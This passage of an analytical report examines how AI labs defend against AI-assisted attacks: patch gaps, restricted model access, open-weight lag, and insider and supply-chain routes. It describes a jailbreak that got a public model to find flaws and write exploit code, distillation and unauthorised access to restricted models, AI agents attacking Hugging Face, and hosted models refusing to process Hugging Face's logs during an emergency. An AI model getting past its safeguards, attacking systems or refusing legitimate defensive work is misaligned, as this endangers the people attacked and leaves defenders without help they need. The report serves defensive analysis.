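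### What if both sides find the same flaws?

The formula assumes that an attacker is no more likely to find the flaws the defender has found than the ones the defender has missed. That is doubtful when both use similar models, because similar models are likely to find the same flaws. In the 92% case, the attacker finds half the flaws and the defender has fixed 90% of all flaws. If the defender has fixed 98% of the flaws the attacker finds, the risk drops to 40%. If it has fixed all of those, the risk is zero, even though a tenth of all flaws remain.

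There is some evidence that different models and teams find the same flaws. The internet company Cloudflare tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and ran other leading models through the same harness. The other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs", according to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In *Shirudo*, Bisi (2026) reviewed four critical flaws in mature, widely used software and noted that in some cases several teams had found the same flaw at almost the same time. These accounts don't provide enough information to calculate a percentage of overlap, but they make it look unlikely that the flaws found by one model or team are statistically independent of those found by another.

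Overlap helps the defender only if the defender searches first and fixes what it finds. If two teams can discover a flaw in the same week, an attacker may discover it that week too, and a fix that takes a month would then be too late. In the formula, a flaw that the defender has found but not fixed counts as open.

It also matters whose model is stronger. If a defender uses last year's model, an attacker with a newer one may find the flaws that the older model missed or did not understand. Cloudflare saw a similar gap between Mythos Preview and other models. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit, while the other models would often spot an interesting bug and describe why it mattered, but stop before establishing whether anyone could exploit it. Many companies leave minor bugs in a backlog for years because each seems harmless alone, so a company that fixes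 only the flaws marked "critical" may be leaving an attacker all the bugs needed for a serious exploit.

New code also brings new flaws, and Anthropic now ships far more code than it did a few years ago. The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that Codex Security, an OpenAI agent that looks for flaws, had scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to a program) in 30 days and found 10,561 high-severity issues, or about one for every 114 commits. If a lab's code were typical and its staff and agents made 1,000 commits a day, they would have about nine high-severity issues to deal with daily.

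The Codex Security total counts issues the agent found in other organisations' code, whether or not anyone fixed them. Still, it suggests that a lab can never finish searching its code for flaws. The lab has to remove flaws faster than it adds them, and checking each change before it ships takes much less work than searching the whole codebase again afterwards.

### Can a rich lab afford to search everything?

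*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a reason to doubt that defenders will ever reach the favourable end of the curve. Older security tools needed little computing power, so a company could run them on everything it owned. But the strongest AI abilities increasingly depend on running a model for a long time, which is expensive. A defender may not be able to afford that across its whole attack surface, while an attacker can pay to search one promising part of it.

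Suppose a thorough search of one component costs $5,000 and a company depends on 10,000 components. Searching them all would cost $50 million, and the company would have to repeat some of the searches whenever its code changes or a stronger model comes out. An attacker could search 20 components for $100,000. If the company can afford to search only half of its components, the attacker can expect about ten of those 20 to be unchecked.

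Cloudflare's experience shows why thorough searches cost so much. It began by pointing a general coding agent at a repository and asking for vulnerabilities. In a repository of 100,000 lines, one such session usefully covered perhaps a tenth of one percent of the code before the agent ran out of room to remember what it had read. Cloudflare then built a system that splits the work into narrow jobs:

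1. One agent maps the program and notes where outsiders can send it data.
2. About fifty "hunters" work at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one place.
3. Another agent, which can't report findings of its own, tries to disprove each one.
4. The system sends areas that the hunters covered thinly back for another look.
5. For a flaw in shared code, further agents check whether an outsider's data can actually reach it.

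Cloudflare considers the last of these checks the most important, because a flaw that no outsider can reach is far less urgent to fix. But all of these agents use computing power, and an attacker who needs only one good flaw can skip most of the checking.

Withers's argument is weaker when the defender is a leading AI lab. A lab pays what it costs to run its models, not the price customers pay, and it can use new models before anyone outside can buy them. It also has its own source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled program. The hypothetical $50 million is less than GPT-4 cost to train, and today's models are worth much more to a thief. If a lab doesn't search its own systems for flaws, it has probably decided to use its chips for research and customers instead.

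Labs can also share some of the work, because a fix in an open-source program protects everyone who installs it, which can mean thousands of defenders. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that support much of the internet and of its own infrastructure, and has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. It can't do the same with commercial software whose makers keep the code private, so there it depends on its suppliers, some of whom may be in the position that Withers described.

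Withers also argues that defenders need reliable tools while attackers can tolerate failures and collateral damage, and this argument does apply to rich labs. An attacker may still want an exploit that crashes a target's server nine times out of ten, but a fix that crashes the lab's own servers is a serious problem. Cloudflare let the model write some of its own patches, and a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else the code depended on. OpenAI had to withdraw very few of Codex's fixes in its own sprint, but it relied on tests and human review, which take time that an attacker doesn't need to spend.

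### How many flaws have defenders fixed?

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, is the largest published test of whether defenders can keep up. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software access to its Mythos Preview model. In the first month or so, Anthropic and these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

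Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 its partners had fixed in total. The clearest result comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for one release of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. A developer with paid staff and full control of its code can evidently handle hundreds of reports at once.

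For open-source projects, Anthropic published figures for each stage.

| High- or critical-severity flaws, to May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Flaws that security experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Of those, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those, real and as serious as the model thought | 1,094 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, flaws that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

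Experts, mostly from six outside security firms, confirmed that 91% of the reported flaws they checked were real, although the model had overrated the severity of many. Most of the delay comes after the model finds a flaw, because someone has to reproduce it, check that no fix exists, write a careful report and design a repair. The 530 also include some reports that were sent unchecked because certain maintainers asked for them straight away.

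Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because many of the reports were only weeks old and Anthropic probably missed some fixes, which maintainers do not always announce. But the average repair time that Anthropic gave for serious flaws, two weeks, may be too low, since the slowest repairs were still unfinished and may not have been counted. Some maintainers, already flooded with poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

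Firms fixed flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects did. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was faster because the firms were repairing code they owned, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for volunteers. The comparison is rough because the flaws in the firms' code may have been simpler or less severe.

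A lab can repair its own login system in hours, as OpenAI did after Hacktron's report, but it also runs a great deal of software that volunteers maintain. Unlike most users, a lab has engineers who can write a fix for that software themselves, install it privately and offer it to the maintainers, instead of waiting for the maintainers to release one. They then have to keep their private version up to date, which becomes a burden if they do it for hundreds of programs.

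Attackers could also steal the backlog, which is small enough to copy in seconds. By May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported, plus 455 that it had reported but did not know to be fixed. A thief could use many of these as zero-days. A lab that searches the world's software for flaws therefore gives spies another reason to break in.

### Why a published fix helps attackers

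Researchers usually keep a flaw secret while its maker repairs it. By convention, they publish the details 90 days after discovery or, if a fix appears sooner, about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. But the fix can reveal the flaw much earlier, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and see from the changed lines where the mistake was. An attacker then has to understand a few dozen lines instead of searching through what might be millions.

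Open-source projects often publish the changed code before the finished update reaches users. Maintainers sometimes describe a security fix as routine to hide its importance, but a model can read every change to a program and pick out those that look like security fixes. An attacker could use a model this way, as Anthropic already does with Claude to find out which of the flaws it reported have been fixed without an announcement.

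Once a flaw is public, attackers are almost certain to find it, so the defender's safety depends on installing the fix before someone has a working exploit. A company that takes 20 days to install a fix is safe if attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, but is exposed for 19 days if they need only one.

Two cases from 2026 suggest how short that interval can now be. Opus 5 took about three hours to write a first exploit for the already public flaw in OpenAI's forum. Java4Shell, a flaw in a widely used version of the programming language Java, was in the news by November 18, and on November 23 Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo* described a test that used a working exploit for it. These cases show how quickly skilled people with good models can write an exploit, but not how quickly criminals usually do. Some flaws never get a reliable exploit.

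The number of fixes matters as well as the speed of each one. If a lab has to install 100 serious fixes a year and takes 14 days to install each, about four known flaws are open on an average day. If AI raises the number of fixes to 500 and the lab works at the same pace, about 19 are open. To get back to four, the lab would have to install each fix in under three days. These figures are illustrative, but the fivefold increase is realistic. Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own numbers to keep growing for some time.

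Finding more flaws can make defenders less safe for a while. Publishing a fix is clearly worth it if attackers already knew about the flaw or soon would have. But some old flaws might have stayed hidden for years, and publishing fixes for those endangers everyone who is slow to install them. As models get better at searching, fewer flaws will stay hidden, which strengthens the case for fixing them now.

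According to Cloudflare, more than one security team now aims to have a fix running within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare thinks many companies will waste a lot of money on this. Before installing a fix, a careful company tests whether the rest of its software will still work. If those tests take a day, the company can meet a two-hour target only by skipping them, and the bugs it then misses may be worse than the original flaw.

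Cloudflare would rather limit the harm each flaw can do. It recommends putting defences in front of a program so that attackers can't reach its flaws, separating the parts of a system so that a break-in at one doesn't give access to the others, and being able to install a fix everywhere at once. Cloudflare sells defences of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. Its reasoning is still sound, because separation also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, which fast patching can't do.

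### Shirudo's temporary shields

On November 23, 2026, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source tool for protecting systems during the patch gap. It uses "shields", small programs that each block the specific behaviour an exploit depends on (Zorz, 2026, *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo*). The vulnerable program keeps running while its owners test the real fix. Isovalent, the Cisco division behind the tool, says a shield can also replace the faulty code or monitor for attempts to exploit it.

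Shirudo works on Linux, the operating system that most large computing clusters use, through a Linux feature called eBPF. This lets small programs run at set points inside the system without a restart. A company would use Shirudo roughly as follows:

1. An AI agent or an engineer writes a shield for a particular flaw.
2. The team tests whether the shield stops the attack and still lets normal requests through.
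3. A person approves the shield, and the team adds a digital signature to it.
4. Each machine downloads the shield and checks the signature before loading it.
5. A security chip in the machine records when shields load and unload, so that staff can check later what was running.

The testing step is important because an attack and an ordinary request may use the same operation. Blocking that operation would stop the attack but might also disrupt the service. A good shield has to block the attack and let ordinary requests through, for example by rejecting only input with a certain defect.

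Shirudo grew out of Tetragon, a security tool that Isovalent published in 2022. Tetragon's users write rules in a restricted language designed for people. Isovalent found that this limited AI agents, which are good at writing code and can handle far more detail than a person, so Shirudo lets them write the protective program directly. This makes shields more flexible but also more dangerous. A faulty shield could disrupt a critical machine, and an intruder who obtained the signing key might be able to load hostile code across the company's network. The signatures, the record and the human approval are meant to limit those risks.

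A shield would appeal to a lab mainly because it could avoid restarts. Restarting a cluster can interrupt a training run that occupies thousands of chips, which gives staff a reason to put off installing a fix. If a shield could protect the machines until the next planned pause, the lab would not have to choose between interrupting training and leaving the machines exposed each time a flaw is found.

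The published evidence so far is one controlled test. OpenAI's Codex wrote a shield for Java4Shell, adding a check to the part of Java that decodes a common text format. The team attached the shield to a running copy of Elasticsearch, a program for searching data. It rejected an exploit attempt, and Elasticsearch kept running. As Zorz pointed out, the people who built the tool also ran the test and chose its conditions.

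*OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Shirudo as not yet ready for production. One obstacle is that it needs a particular type of security chip and a specially modified Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). A company would have to prepare its machines before an emergency, and changing the kernel normally requires the restart that Shirudo is meant to avoid. It is also unclear how often Java programs would need a restart. OpenAI says its test did not need one, but Bisi, who has tried Shirudo only in a training lab, writes that shields for Java load when the program starts.

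A more convincing test would use many different flaws and let attackers study each shield for a way round it. Attackers can often trigger the same flaw in more than one way, so a shield that blocks one exploit may not stop a slightly different one. The test would also need to count how many legitimate requests the shields reject and measure how long an agent takes to write a good shield after a flaw becomes public. If a shield takes two days and an exploit takes three hours, attackers still have most of two days to use the flaw.

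OpenAI wants teams to share shields so they can build on each other's work, but a published shield, like a published fix, shows attackers where the flaw is. Those who install it quickly would be better off, but everyone else might be worse off.

A shield also protects only machines where someone thinks to install it, so it could have helped OpenAI's forum in July only if staff had known about the vulnerable image decoder.

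## How long does restricted access keep defenders ahead?

Installing fixes takes time, and AI developers try to give defenders more of it by releasing their strongest models in stages. A lab can first use a new model to search its own systems for flaws. It then offers restricted access, which lets only approved defenders use the model's strongest security skills. Later it sells the model to the public with safeguards that block most help with attacks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that since June 2026 a voluntary US scheme has also let developers offer the government a model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it.

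Attackers who can't get round these limits have to wait for an equally capable model from somewhere else. A defender's head start lasts from when it gets access to a model until attackers get one as capable. The lab therefore has the longest head start, and the defenders who get access last have the shortest.

### Who gets the strongest models first?

Project Glasswing started with about 50 organisations in April 2026, and in June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, so its roughly 200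 partners were at most about one in a thousand of them.

A week later Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

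In August Anthropic began letting customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 to scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. They can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit, because they never communicate with it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that security companies will build the model into their own products in the same way, and that Anthropic will provide $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. This arrangement is much safer than open access, but a suggested fix still shows where a flaw is. A dishonest customer could submit a popular open-source program as their own and learn about flaws in it.

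The two-part release continued in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. According to Anthropic, large customers can apply for any level, while those on cheaper plans can apply only for the one called Defense Access. Independent researchers and maintainers apply as individuals.

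OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now operates under the name Daybreak. Its premise is that security skills should reach defenders broadly but that "access should scale with trust", as OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) put it. OpenAI now offers these levels:

| Access | Who can get it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | General models with normal safeguards |
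| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on older models, up to GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with occasional exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Some Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber as well |

OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most security teams. But a Blue customer who uses GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same safeguards as the general public, and must switch to an older model for fewer refusals. Many approved defenders therefore have less of a head start than their approval suggests. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers too.

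According to *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026), in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, to be used over six months, with priority for defenders who have few resources. Defenders still need OpenAI's approval, so the subsidy doesn't guarantee access.

Some obvious candidates for access had to wait. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the rollout of Mythos within the US government had not gone smoothly, including for an important cybersecurity agency. Hugging Face was not in Glasswing when OpenAI's agents attacked the company. Siddharth Yadav, who writes on technology for the think tank ORF Middle East, says Hugging Face was neither a security company nor an operator of critical infrastructure.

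### How far behind are open-weight models?

Brockman wrote that companies had released open-weight models with security skills only a few months behind those of the best models. Anyone can download such a model and remove its refusals, so its release date is a reasonable estimate of when ordinary attackers catch up.

In July 2026, Britain's AISI independently estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. It gave both the same tests, matched open-weight models with closed models that scored similarly, and counted the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

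The shorter figure comes from 70 separate security tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated company network called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had fewer simulated networks than tasks and treated the network results as weaker evidence.

AISI had estimated that the length of security tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, a model four months behind the best could handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind, about a third as long. This gap is useful to defenders, but many break-ins don't need the best model.

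The size of the lag depends on how catching up is measured. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones a little over three months after Mythos Preview, but only once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a test of writing exploits for Chrome, according to NIST, the best American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

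Results on CyScenarioBench, the testing firm Irregular's test of long attacks, show a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, every model with published results scored zero. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had done the same by the summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. By November, Mythos 5.2 was scoring 76%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An open-weight model can therefore match the first closed-model successes within a few months and still be far behind the best current model.

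The lower price of open-weight models partly makes up for their lag. AISI calculated that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help when a model succeeds occasionally, but not when the attack requires a step the model can't do.

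### Is that long enough?

The head start that Mythos Preview gave defenders depends on when they got access and how long open-weight models take to match it. The table uses the shortest and longest of AISI's 2026 estimates of that time, and the longest of its 2025 estimates. For simplicity, it treats Mythos 5, which the August customers received, as no better than Mythos Preview.

| Defenders | If the lag is 4 months | If it is 7 months | If it is 10 months |
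|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners, April | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| Second group, June | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Claude Security customers, August | None | About 2½ months | About 5½ months |

Kimi K3's results suggest that AISI's estimate of four months was too short for this model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances, and AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. Still, the far more numerous businesses that first used Mythos through Claude Security had much less time than the first partners.

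A few months is enough time to fix most individual flaws. OpenAI fixed its login flaw within a day, and Anthropic found that open-source maintainers took about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. The patch gap that let Hacktron into OpenAI's forum lasted at least 67 days, but even that would fit within a four-month head start.

Larger security projects take longer. Anthropic's broad hardening programme is due in July 2027, about 15 months after Mythos Preview appeared. That is more than twice the longest lag that AISI measured in 2026. Even on their faster schedule, Anthropic and OpenAI don't aim to finish replacing their own cryptography until the first half of 2027. By the time these projects finish, attackers will probably have open-weight models at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April 2026.

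By then, the labs will have newer models too. A lab can therefore keep its models several months ahead of attackers' models indefinitely and still never have defences ready for the models attackers already have. A better model can help the lab finish its defences sooner, but the lab still has to wait for suppliers to deliver hardware, and its staff still need time to replace systems that a training run depends on.

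### How defenders lose the lead

When one lab restricts a model, its competitors can still release similar ones. GPT-5.5 matched much of Mythos Preview's performance on AISI's tests in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. By the time of the Kimi K3 tests, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. OpenAI also limited its specialised security models, but Hacktron used Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic sold to everyone.

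When a competitor publishes a model's weights, the loss is permanent, because nobody can correct or withdraw the copies. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, and Moonshot published the weights anyway.

Moonshot was more careful with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. It said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), it did this partly by cutting data about hacking before it released the weights. This could lengthen defenders' lead, because removing a refusal takes a user much less effort than teaching the model a skill it lacks. But Moonshot also says the model rivals the best American ones at coding, and Opus 5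 wrote Hacktron's exploit without any deliberate training in exploitation. People who download K3.1 Pro can also train it on their own hacking data.

Attackers can also try to get restricted skills out of a public model through a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past its safeguards. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had jailbroken it. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

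The jailbreak appears to have given attackers little they didn't already have. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past such a filter gets answers only to those requests. Anthropic then trained a new filter that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more ordinary programming work.

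The greater danger is a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, although Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The publicly available Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 62%. On this test, an attacker who could fully jailbreak Opus 5.5 would have a better tool than approved defenders had one version earlier.

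Other people have used a restricted model without permission. A handful of members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that information from an earlier breach at another company helped the group find the model. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. This seems to be the same incident as the two weeks of unauthorised use described in Anthropic's August risk report. If the group had been hostile, the first Glasswing partners would have had no head start over it.

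The risk that an outsider gains access grows as a programme admits more defenders. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider use its access. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does is about 39%, and with 200 it is about 87%. The hardware keys that OpenAI requires of individual users reduce the risk, but OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks won't prevent all misuse. OpenAI can at least close an account once it notices a problem.

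A competitor can also shorten the lag through distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder suggested that this might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at writing exploits. Hosted models refuse most requests for exploits, so someone copying their answers would collect many examples of good programming and few of good attacks. If that is right, safeguards slow competitors as well as criminals, but they don't stop general programming skill from passing to the new model.

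Theft of the weights would be the worst of these losses, because the thief would immediately have the defenders' best tool. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a thief who stole the public version and trained away any remaining refusals would have most of the restricted version's capabilities. A thief who took a model before its release would be ahead of every defender except the lab. Holding a model back for longer therefore makes its weights more valuable to steal, so the lab needs to secure them better.

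### The dispute over restriction

Supporters of restricted access can point to the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners found in about a month. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards, attackers could have started searching for the same flaws on the same day as defenders, and overloaded open-source maintainers would have had no head start.

Yadav argues that restricting access leaves people who need protection without it, because nobody can list the next victims in advance. Most developing countries cannot join the restricted-access programmes, so a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with publicly available tools. Yadav recommends that countries build their defences on open-weight models, which Hugging Face turned to in an emergency when hosted models refused to process its logs.

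Open-weight models also can't be switched off by a company or government. In June, US export controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension affected the NSA, which had been using Mythos. About 100 organisations got Mythos back after two weeks, and Fable 5 returned after 19 days, about a sixth of a four-month head start. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, complained to Nextgov that the controls restricted only "organizations that desperately need to test their systems and code". Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

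But a defender who relies on open-weight models has no head start over attackers who use the same ones. Yadav also writes that recent Chinese models have disproved the assumption that the most important advances happen mainly in the United States. AISI's and NIST's results don't support this for security, where the best open-weight models were closer than before but still clearly behind. His argument is strongest for organisations that can't get better models, though those that can would do well to keep an open-weight model as a backup.

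Restriction also gives Anthropic and OpenAI a great deal of influence over who can defend themselves well and which security firms have the best products to sell. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this as a new centre of power in the industry. Both labs also sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in who gets access. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this problem without helping attackers. Yadav notes that Anthropic doesn't even publish the list of Glasswing members.

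Anthropic's August changes answer part of Yadav's objection, because a company can now have Mythos check its code without direct access to the model. They would not have solved Hugging Face's problem, which was to understand an attack that had already happened. Approval can also come too late, since Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days and the agents at Hugging Face did all their work in four and a half days. The companies that restrict access could approve many more organisations in advance for narrow tasks such as reading logs, which help an attacker far less than writing exploits does.

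AI labs never have to wait for access to their own models, but the outside developers who write much of their software may. In July, OpenAI had some of the best security models in the world, and Hacktron still got in through an image decoder that OpenAI did not maintain. A lab therefore has good reason to give early access to the maintainers of the software it runs, including volunteers who would not be on any list of critical organisations.

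## Which ways into a lab stay open when its software is fixed?

Better models can help a lab and its suppliers remove flaws from their software, but several ways in don't require a flaw in the lab's own code. An employee can copy files they are allowed to read, an attacker can log in with a stolen password, and a supplier can unknowingly pass on malicious code. AI affects some of these routes much more than others. Labs have also opened a new route by connecting AI agents to their code, files and messages.

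### Employees who steal or come under pressure

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole AI secrets without hacking anything. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the chips, network cards and software that Google uses to combine thousands of processors into one machine for training AI. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

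In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The remaining trade-secret counts carried up to ten years in prison each, but on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, plus nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities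 over trade secret theft*, 2026).

The judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding kept copying files for about a year. He copied two thousand pages, or roughly six a day, which is less than many engineers read for work, so a limit on outgoing data would not have caught him. Checking where the files went would have been more useful, since an engineer has little reason to keep confidential chip designs in a personal account.

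AI probably helps the defender more than the thief here. A model could help a dishonest employee pick out the most valuable documents, but Ding managed without one. A lab can have AI search its internal records, as Anthropic plans to, for access that a person's job doesn't explain. But thieves are rare. If one of a lab's 5,000 employees is a thief and the monitoring wrongly flags 1% of honest staff, about 50 innocent people will come under suspicion. Investigating them takes time, and staff who feel watched may leave.

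AI can do much less to defend a lab when someone bribes or threatens an employee. It might help a spy find people with debts or vulnerable relatives and write them convincing messages. The lab is better protected by an old rule that nobody can access the weights alone. Governments also vet people before giving them access to secrets, but Thiergart argues that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry. She informally estimates that a very high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and that some of them hold posts nobody else could fill. She proposes that the labs develop faster vetting that is open to foreigners.

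### Stolen credentials and the TanStack attack

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target trusts. In May 2026, one such attack reached OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI through TanStack, a family of free components for building websites. The attackers wanted credentials, which would let them into more systems without another exploit.

They first proposed a harmless-looking change to TanStack's code. The project's automated build system, which turns code into finished packages, trusted this outside contribution more than it should have. When the maintainers later released unrelated work, the system published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It collected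 credentials on each developer's machine, then tried to add itself to any packages the developer maintained.

The attackers used temporary credentials that TanStack's build system could issue for itself, and never stole the project's publishing password. Making credentials expire quickly helps little when malware is running inside the system that issues them.

| Company | What the attack reached | Consequences |
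|---|---|---|
| TanStack | Its build system | 84 malicious package versions |
| OpenAI | Two employees' devices and some code repositories | Stolen credentials, and new certificates for its apps |
| Mistral AI | One developer's device | Malicious versions of its own packages, online for about three hours |

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took only "limited credential material" from repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI found no sign that they had taken customer data or other code. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. A criminal with a working certificate might pass off malicious software as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no such fakes, but it replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by June 12.

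Mistral was a victim of the malware and also spread it through its own software packages. One set of infected packages could not run because a file was missing, but another stole credentials, according to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026). The company says its own infrastructure was unaffected. The hackers, a group called TeamPCP, then offered to sell what they said were 450 of Mistral's code repositories, including code for training models, for about $25,000, as TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported. If the offer was genuine, one infected supplier led to the theft of some of the research secrets that a lab finds hardest to guard.

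After an earlier supply-chain incident, OpenAI began configuring its machines to reject recently published packages, but it had not yet reached these two devices. Requiring packages to be even one day old would have been enough, because outsiders spotted the malicious TanStack versions within about 20 minutes. The quick detection was partly luck, since the malware had accidentally broken TanStack's tests. The project admitted that the malware might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

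Security fixes also arrive as new package versions, so a lab that waits a week before installing anything leaves known flaws open for that week. Installing everything within two hours, however, risks installing an attack. Models can help by comparing each new version with the last and picking out urgent fixes and suspicious additions.

No published account attributes the attack's success to AI. TanStack blamed weaknesses in its build process, and OpenAI's statement doesn't mention the attackers using AI. However, when TeamPCP later published the worm's code, it added the note "Is it vibe coded? Yes", according to SC Media's *TeamPCP releases 'vibe coded' Shai-Hulud source code, issues challenge*. Vibe coding means letting a model write a program with little human checking. If the claim is true, AI helped to write malware that reached a leading lab. That would be a partial exception to the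 lack of known hostile AI-assisted break-ins at such companies, but nobody has shown that a model found the weakness that let the worm in.

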